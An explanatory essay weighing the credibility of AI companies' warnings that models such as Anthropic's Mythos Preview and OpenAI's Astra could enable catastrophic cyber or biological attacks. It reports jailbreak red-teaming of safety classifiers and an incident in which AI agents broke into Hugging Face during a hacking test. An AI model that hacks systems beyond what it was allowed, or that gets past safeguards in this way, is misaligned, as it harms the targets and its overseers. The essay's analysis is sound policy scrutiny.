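# How credible are AI companies' warnings that their models could enable catastrophic attacks?

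## What a catastrophic-misuse warning claims

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It added that once this ability spread beyond people who would use it carefully, the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

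An announcement of this kind is a catastrophic-misuse warning: a developer's public claim that people could use its model to cause severe, large-scale harm. Such warnings go back at least to 2019, when OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, and they have become far more common since 2025. Most concern cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics answer that the warnings advertise the product, rest on evidence that outsiders cannot check, or mistake a test result for a danger. (Companies also warn that a model might do harm with no malicious person behind it. That is a different claim and needs different evidence.)

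The companies define catastrophe differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no such figure and describes catastrophic risks as things like "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For scale, Anthropic roughly estimates that all cybercrime worldwide costs $500 billion a year. An attack that shuts one hospital for a week is a disaster for its patients but falls far short of both definitions.

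### Some terms

Cyber warnings depend on the distinction between vulnerability discovery and exploit development, which is easy to blur. Vulnerability discovery means finding a software flaw that an attacker could use. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working means of attack, which is separate work and can fail. According to the April announcement, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A crash can do real damage, but it does not give the attacker control of the machine. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview went further and chained several flaws together to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

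A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers, so no patch exists. An N-day is a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere (the N stands for the number of days since disclosure). A model that can exploit only N-days is still useful to a criminal, because many organisations install patches late.

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what other available tools allow. Suppose a student with textbooks and a search engine completes four of the ten stages of a laboratory task, and a similar student who also has an AI model completes five. The uplift is the one extra stage, however expert the model's answers looked.

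### The five steps of a warning

A warning usually contains a chain of claims in a sentence or two. The chain starts with a test score. For example, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit real-world software vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, scored 66.6 percent. The chain ends with a catastrophe, and three other claims connect it to the score.

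| Step | Cyber example | Biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores | A model beats its predecessor on CyberGym | A model answers more questions correctly about troubleshooting laboratory work |
| Success on real targets | The model finds an unknown flaw in OpenBSD | The model's advice works at a laboratory bench, in a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task |
| Uplift to attackers | A gang with no specialists gets into networks that defeated it when it had only its older tools | Novices with the model finish work at which novices with only the internet fail |
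| Actual use by attackers | Investigators trace a real intrusion to someone using the model | Police find that a plotter relied on the model |
| Catastrophic harm | An attack cripples power grids or hospitals on a national scale | A deliberate release kills thousands |

Each step makes the next more likely, but none establishes it. Tests offer a simplified setting, a known answer and usually no defender who might notice the attack. The model may also have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. The company suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did far better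 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

Success on a real target depends on who is using the model. A developer's own staff find flaws using expertise, computing power and a version of the model with few or no restrictions. OpenAI deliberately tests versions that almost never refuse, and says its published Astra results reflect a special tier of access, not the default product. A stranger with an ordinary account faces refusals and monitoring. The model might add little for an expert attacker, who could already do the work, or for a novice, who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A model that its developer keeps private gives attackers no uplift for now, so a warning about it is really about the next equally capable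 model from any company.

Uplift also doesn't guarantee use. Attackers need a motive and access, and many need only stolen passwords. Even an attack that uses a model may fail because defenders contain the intrusion or a would-be poisoner can't obtain materials. An early warning can still be reasonable, because a company that waited until an attack succeeded would be too late to warn anyone about it. OpenAI argues similarly in its framework that new kinds of risk may call for strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

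The April announcement gave the strongest evidence for the lowest of these steps. Anthropic published test scores and named real flaws, since repaired, in widely used software. On uplift, it claimed that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws had "all dropped dramatically", but it published no comparison of people working with and without the model. Its claims about use by attackers and severe harm were forecasts. One can consistently accept the lower steps and doubt the upper ones, as some specialists roughly did. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's capabilities matter, but not all of them accepted the most alarming claims.

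### Unprecedented compared with what

Anthropic called Mythos Preview's cyber skills a leap. OpenAI wrote of attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale" in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Nobody can test such descriptions without knowing what is being compared, and companies switch between several comparisons.

The CyberGym figures compare Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own earlier model, so they measure the company's progress. They would be the same if a rival had reached 83 percent a year earlier. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several popular benchmarks. This comparison is more useful for judging danger, because withholding one model does little to hinder attackers if they can rent an equally capable one elsewhere.

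"All but the most skilled humans" is a comparison with experts, and the result depends on how much time and money each side gets and whether the task is to find one bug or carry out a whole operation. A model could be much faster and cheaper than a good team of researchers without finding anything the team would have missed. Its speed and cost would still matter.

Another relevant comparison is with the tools attackers already have. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic presumably chose this case because it is striking, but one case cannot establish how often the model outperforms older tools, or which flaws they catch that it misses.

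OpenAI defines its formal capability levels by comparison with existing pathways to severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as capability that could amplify those pathways, and Critical capability as capability that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways". "New" describes the way of causing harm, so a record benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model opens a new pathway.

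### Safety thresholds

Many warnings now come from a standing procedure in which a developer sets a capability level in advance, called a safety threshold, and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. Anthropic adopted this approach in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes it as a set of if-then commitments. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades those frameworks.

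In outline, OpenAI staff put a new model through automated tests, having chosen beforehand the score on each that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed it or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or outside testing. The panel then recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. A model at the High level needs those safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI also promises to publish its findings for major releases, so a warning can result from a rule the company wrote before it had that model to sell, which makes it somewhat more credible. But test scores alone don't determine the decision, which also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available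 evidence".

The High and Critical thresholds require very different capabilities. In cybersecurity, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A Critical model can, without human intervention, produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A Critical model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole production cycle without people.

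Anthropic's current policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, which the notes *CB Threat Models* label CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain known kinds of weapon and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new kinds, so that a well-funded team could do so without one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

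These definitions measure uplift against an unusual baseline. OpenAI's High level for biology compares the model with tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 level compares it with a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A model can therefore pass either threshold even if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what a rival's recent model already offers. Crossing a threshold reflects the progress of AI as a whole since the baseline year and doesn't show how much of it came from the new model.

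Anthropic's table also has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its two remaining entries cover misaligned AI systems and automated research. The Mythos Preview announcement, the company's most prominent cyber warning, cites no threshold, so readers can't check it against a published definition as they can OpenAI's cyber warnings.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and attach no measurable condition. They gave every company less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, though they graded against practice in fields like aviation and nuclear power and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a new field. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,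 makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. Readers have to look for its deciding tests in the documents on individual models.

Companies also revise their thresholds, so a claim that a model has not crossed one needs a date. Anthropic (2026) lists a revision of the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the older text concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework now that models are reaching the top levels.

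### "We cannot rule it out"

Sometimes a developer makes a precautionary designation, treating a model as past a threshold because it cannot rule the capability out, although the model has not demonstrated it. For example, on 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it went further and stated that Astra meets the threshold. OpenAI said that in expert-led assessments, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them to run commands on the host computer. It had also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to give an unprivileged user full control.

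A company that claims to have shown a dangerous capability needs a demonstration that others could in principle repeat. "We cannot rule it out" is partly a statement about the tests. It can be true even of a harmless model, if the tests have become too easy to distinguish it from a dangerous one or the company has not had time to run better ones. The August statement would still have been honest if Astra had turned out in September to fall well short of Critical. For the same reason, a precautionary designation does not confirm a danger. Anthropic has had the same difficulty outside misuse. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

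Even the September statement relied partly on judgement. The definition requires exploits across *many* critical systems and at every level of severity. The examples in OpenAI's post come from a browser, an operating system and one browser engine. The rest is inference, possibly sound, by people who had access to the model.

### The forms of a warning, and what outsiders can check

The most detailed form of warning is the system card, a technical report that a company publishes alongside a model. The one for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Outsiders can see which tests the company ran, compare the scores and look for caveats, but they can seldom repeat the tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes what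 they would need. To check a finding about uplift towards chemical or biological weapons, for example, they would need the test protocol, the threshold and the reasoning behind it, and the scope of the test set. Companies almost never publish the protocol or the reasoning. The paper is mainly about claims that a model is safe, but checking a claim that a model is dangerous requires the same materials. It considers Mythos Preview the most cooperative case available because independent evaluations exist, but notes that key passages of Anthropic's risk report remain redacted and that outsiders still cannot reproduce the claims that bear on safety.

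System cards can change after publication, so the version matters. The Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026), for example, carries amendments dated 22 and 29 September. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports and has said it will work towards regular outside review of them. It is obliged to obtain outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. A biological or cyber danger does not trigger this obligation.

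Blog posts are shorter and more selective, but they may include evidence that outsiders can check. Once a flaw is fixed, any competent programmer can examine it. For flaws still unfixed in April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a text. When the company later releases the text, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text existed on the earlier date. Until then, no one can tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious, or even real. OpenAI gave its August statement about Astra to a news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A story like that confirms little beyond what the company claimed and when.

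Private briefings are the hardest to assess. Anthropic has described continuing discussions with US officials about Mythos Preview, and Digital Watch also reports briefings in Britain. The public can learn that these meetings took place, but not what officials saw unless a government publishes something, ideally the results of its own tests.

A restricted release is an action that outsiders can observe. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Those users can try the model on their own code and report what they find, though Anthropic picked them and offered up to $100 million in free usage. Restrictions also differ in scope. Anthropic restricted access to the whole model, while OpenAI limited access to Astra's advanced cyber functions and released the rest on 3 September.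 *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed.

Open letters and statements of principle contain the fewest testable claims. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls for shared capability thresholds and admits to making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It also mentions a September pause in training and evaluation, at what it calls a real competitive cost. Outsiders may be able to confirm the pause, but only OpenAI's internal records would show the cost.

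## The companies' case for taking the warnings seriously

### From leaked draft to public release

The public first heard about Mythos on 26 March 2026, when Fortune revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft blog post about the model, in a data store that anyone could search. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the draft, in which Anthropic wrote that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that a wave of similar models would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. The company planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own code. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and blamed the leak on human error.

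The leak shows that, at least twelve days before the announcement, Anthropic had settled on its main argument and its plan to put defenders first. It reveals less about what Anthropic's staff privately believed, because the draft was publicity material, laid out as a web page with headings and a publication date.

Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. This claim is stronger than anything in the April announcement, which doesn't say when the harm it predicts would happen. The claim became public only through unnamed sources, so nobody can hold Anthropic to its exact wording.

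On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos and confined it to Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote that it hoped eventually to give all its users models as capable as Mythos, once it could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less risky Claude Opus model.

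Two months later, Anthropic judged that the safeguards were ready, and on 9 June it released one new model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, for example, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, because it was no longer certain that its older, narrower block on bioweapons questions was enough. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

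The evidence for that confidence was mixed. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards on almost any request, and did not find one. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic concedes that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. The company had withheld a model it considered dangerous from the public in April, but from June it relied on filters to block access to a public model's dangerous abilities. It later suspended and then restored access to both versions, and on 6 October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access for qualified security professionals.

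### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argues that defenders need a head start on attackers, and that limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview gives them one. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out most of this reasoning in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* on the day of the announcement. They work for Anthropic and ran the tests themselves.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the ability came from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding what the code does, so a company that builds a better programming assistant also makes it better at attacking software, even if it doesn't intend to. If this is right, other companies will build models with the same ability just by improving their products.

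Outsiders can't inspect the training data, and the word "explicitly" leaves open how much security work the model saw among its ordinary programming tasks. But the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on this premise, because companies can evidently also train models in the skill on purpose. Nolan reports that OpenAI said in February that it had directly trained a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to identify vulnerabilities.

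Anthropic also claims that Mythos Preview is good at developing exploits as well as finding vulnerabilities. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That imbalance favoured defenders, who can start repairing a flaw once they find it, while attackers still have to build a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues say that public models, including Opus 4.6, could already find many hundreds of flaws for companies that had never tried using such models. The new danger therefore comes mostly from what Mythos Preview can do with a flaw after finding it.

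### The April tests

Anthropic's clearest evidence on this point comes from tests on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and got partway on another 29 attempts.

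The comparison is between two Anthropic models and counts successful attempts, so the 181 successes may involve fewer than 181 different flaws. Still, luck cannot plausibly explain the difference between two successes and 181. If Anthropic tested both models under similar conditions, Mythos Preview was much better at this task than its predecessor.

The second test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, which tests important software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes, a method called fuzzing. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these projects and graded the worst crash it could cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3, their highest, once.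 Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Ten successes in 7,000 runs is about one in 700, which would be a poor rate for most products. But an attacker can repeat the search cheaply and may need only one flaw in the right program. The scores do not measure how widely people use those ten programs, or whether an attacker could reach the flaws in normal use.

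The decades-old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are a different kind of evidence, because Anthropic is implicitly comparing the model with every person and tool that had examined the code before. The OpenBSD flaw was in a feature added in 1998. Anthropic's researchers ran the model on the operating system a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and also got several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The 16-year-old flaw there came from a 2003 programming choice that became exploitable in principle when developers reorganised the code in 2010.

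These finds show that the model can notice flaws that many careful reviewers missed. They are weaker evidence that it is dangerous. The most serious flaw that a thousand runs found in OpenBSD only allows a crash. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical and think it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. To show that the model made the difference, rather than the money and attention, Anthropic would have had to spend the same sum on human experts or on an older model.

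The April post also contains one piece of evidence about uplift. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried, how often they failed or how they would have done with Opus 4.6. The participants were also professional engineers with insider access.

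### How soon others will catch up

Anthropic expects similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who are less careful with them. It bases this on the recent trend. According to Carlini and colleagues, language models could exploit only fairly simple flaws a few months before April, and a few months earlier they could not find any hard-to-spot flaws. The researchers see no reason for the progress to stop at Mythos Preview.

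A trend covering less than a year is weak evidence for when any particular rival will catch up. But the forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it fits what OpenAI later said about Astra, which it described in similar terms less than five months after the Mythos announcement. Each company was describing its own model, however, which is weaker evidence than a test of both by the same outsider. If the forecast is right, holding a model back can delay the spread of the ability by months at most.

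### Why a published patch helps attackers

A head start matters more because not everyone installs patches immediately. Patches also help attackers, because a skilled person can compare the software before and after the repair, work out what was wrong, and attack machines that still run the old version. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, argue that this makes N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days.

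This work used to take specialists a long time, which protected slow organisations. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch that would have stopped it. The security firm Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Patching schedules developed around delays of that length. Even a fairly quick service for updating Windows machines takes about a week to offer a patch to 90 percent of them, and it forces a restart only on day 11. In the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the fix had typically been visible in the public source code for 19 days before users received it.

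Xiao and colleagues, also writing for Anthropic, tested how far a model shortens the work. They gave several Claude models, without internet access, 18 patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel. The Windows flaws all became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. For each patch, a model first had to trigger the flaw, which proves that it had identified the flaw correctly, and then build an exploit. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, the next-best model overall.

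| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: flaws triggered, out of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: flaws triggered, out of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: exploits giving full control | 8 | 0 |

The two models are fairly close at triggering flaws but far apart at exploiting them, which fits the April results. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing charges, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. It took full control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Organisations use such ratings to help decide what to patch first, but the ratings may now be a poor guide.

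The set-up leaves out much of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript component running without the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits started from an ordinary account on the target machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must still choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But they also write that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise", which goes further than their results. In their tests, the model exploited fewer than half of the patched flaws, and the Firefox work took longer than an afternoon. No novice took part, and specialists had prepared the test environment.

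By September, Anthropic was putting less weight on exploits. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) calls AI-built exploits a danger but argues that AI adds more risk in the other stages of an attack, where it lets criminals work faster and hit more targets with fewer resources. If so, the April and June tests measure the smaller part of the risk.

### What a head start can achieve

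Anthropic warns of a dangerous period before defenders adjust to language models, not of a lasting advantage for attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect the models to follow the same course as fuzzing tools. When those tools first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defence. Project Glasswing is meant to help defenders through the dangerous period.

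The plan depends on people fixing flaws about as quickly as the model finds them. As of April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, by Anthropic's count, and more than 99 percent of them still had no patch. Anthropic was paying outside specialists to check reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

Project Glasswing is also in tension with the N-day argument, because every flaw that the partners repair produces a patch that attackers can study for clues to the flaw. The programme therefore does most for organisations that update quickly, such as large cloud companies, and least for hospitals with old medical devices or factories with control systems that they can rarely switch off. A catastrophic attack might well target systems like these. Anthropic urges everyone to install patches sooner, which is sensible advice,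 but the operators of such equipment often can't follow it.

### OpenAI's case for Astra

OpenAI's argument is narrower. It rests on a written threshold and a judgement that a model has reached it, rather than on a forecast about rivals. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it said that Astra might be Critical, citing expert assessments as well as its early test results. It said it was disclosing this so early to be open with the public and with security specialists.

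The designation of 1 September rested on more evidence. The strongest came from the new test of 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI reports that during the test the model also found two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, and used them to attack the engine. Contamination of the training data cannot easily explain that result. OpenAI began disclosing both flaws to the maintainers, so at least one outside party can check them.

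OpenAI then argued that it could release the model anyway. It ran its own tests of whether users could trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, and Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts that OpenAI considers risky, have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

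OpenAI was also worried that its models might attack without a malicious person directing them. This had happened in July, when agents built on earlier OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names this incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. These delays show that OpenAI was worried, but not how much of that worry was about human attackers.

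### The August open letter and later warnings

On 27 August the two companies made a joint appeal. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* said that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. It listed hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure as at risk. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies also signed, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

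The signatories asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident already under way. They wanted governments to fund cyber defence for essential services that cannot afford it, and AI companies to give defenders access, money and practical help. Much of this would be worth doing even if the forecast were wrong, because the letter also covers old problems such as unpatched software and weak passwords.

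The letter contains no test results and no estimate of damage. Its hundred signatures show that the worry had spread well beyond two AI companies, but many signatories may have relied on the same few sources. The forecast has a rough deadline, so it is easier to check than most. If attacks have not become much more common and more sophisticated by early 2027, the signatories will have been wrong about the timing.

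OpenAI issued its next major warning on 5 November, when it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rates Critical. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave access only to a limited number of customers, who use such models for authorised attacks on their own or their clients' systems. OpenAI said the model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* (2026) reports that Mozilla credited OpenAI's researchers with several of the flaws it repaired in October, which independently confirms part of the claim. In the Linux kernel, an automated system built around the model flagged 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them and produced 948 working exploits. OpenAI obtained these exploits under controlled conditions, and they give more power to someone who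 already has an account on the machine.

A claim reported in December went further, with less support. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that US officials said both companies had built software able to break certain encryption standards that protect banking and government secrets. The article does not specify which standards or under what conditions, so readers cannot judge how serious this is.

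The head-start argument depends on keeping the models from being stolen, and the same article gives reason to doubt that the companies can. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights, the internal numbers that make up a model. Security assessments put both companies at the third level or below. One former White House official called this well below what is needed against a state such as China. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security could not stop the most capable government hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. A government that stole the weights would have the model without its classifiers or access rules, and defenders would lose their head start over that government.

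## The sceptics' case

Critics of these warnings disagree with one another. Some think Mythos Preview is little better than the models before it. Others accept that it is unusually good at attacking software but expect the harm to resemble the cybercrime of the past decade. A third group says little about the model and objects to how Anthropic and OpenAI talk about it. Articles often mix these complaints, so a reply to one can look like a reply to all.

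### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the boasts of a technology's makers. A critic who warns that an app will control everyone's mind accepts its maker's claim that the app is extraordinarily effective, and disagrees only about whether that is good. The hosts of Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* took the idea from his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists, but *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay by Ioan Marc Jones (2026) for the campaign group Pull The Plug, applies the word to companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products to make them sound powerful.

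Some of the exaggeration about Mythos came from the press. Thomas Friedman of the New York Times wrote that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic's announcement did not go that far. The company reported thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and many readers inferred that the model could break into anything. A New Statesman columnist, who had mocked AI companies for advertising each product as a demon about to escape its cage, pointed out the difference between what Anthropic reported and what readers inferred. Anthropic benefits from the exaggerated headlines, although it isn't responsible for all of them.

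Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio reasons that a company hoping to be among the most valuable in history has to persuade investors that its technology is the most powerful in history, and that saying it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful.

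If Serazio is right, proving that the companies are sincere would not answer his criticism. Still, a commercial motive would not make their warnings false. It is a reason to discount their word, but it matters much less when outsiders can check the evidence. They can examine the repaired flaws that Anthropic reported in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, but for the company's forecasts of severe harm, the public mostly has only its word.

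Serazio and Jones were both responding to predictions that AI will wipe out humanity. Jones complains that Coxon gave no evidence and hardly any detail, which is a fair complaint about a resignation post but not about a document that names flaws in particular programs. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, which makes it less likely that fear is aimed at ordinary customers. Fear makes more sense as a pitch to investors, governments and corporate security departments, but that explanation would need support from the companies' revenue, prices and plans to sell shares.

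### Missing evidence

The BBC reporters Liv McMahon and Joe Tidy, quoted in The Week's *AI arms race*, called the mix of fear and excitement a hallmark of AI marketing. They conceded that too little was known about Mythos to tell whether the fears were justified. Several security specialists blame Anthropic for that uncertainty.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and one of the most widely read writers on computer security, published *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) on 8 June, after Anthropic had released a progress report on the programme. He welcomed the large number of flaws the model was finding but was puzzled that almost none had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data", and called it a big problem that Anthropic would not release details and expected people to trust it.

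In the same post, Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. A reader commented that Schneier couldn't know this either without the unreleased data. Missing data can justify suspending judgement about Anthropic's claim, but Schneier needs evidence of his own to call it false.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, argues that people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until someone independent has checked it. A company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, so even accurate figures can be misleading.

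Newport doesn't quite follow this rule, which is harder than it sounds. He uses Anthropic's own CyberGym scores to argue that the improvement was modest. He also cites two reports that small public models had found the same flaws as Mythos. A reader pointed out that both reports described the same experiment, in which staff at the security firm AISLE had shown the models the faulty code directly, often with hints. Sceptics' claims need checking too, especially when they come from companies that sell security products.

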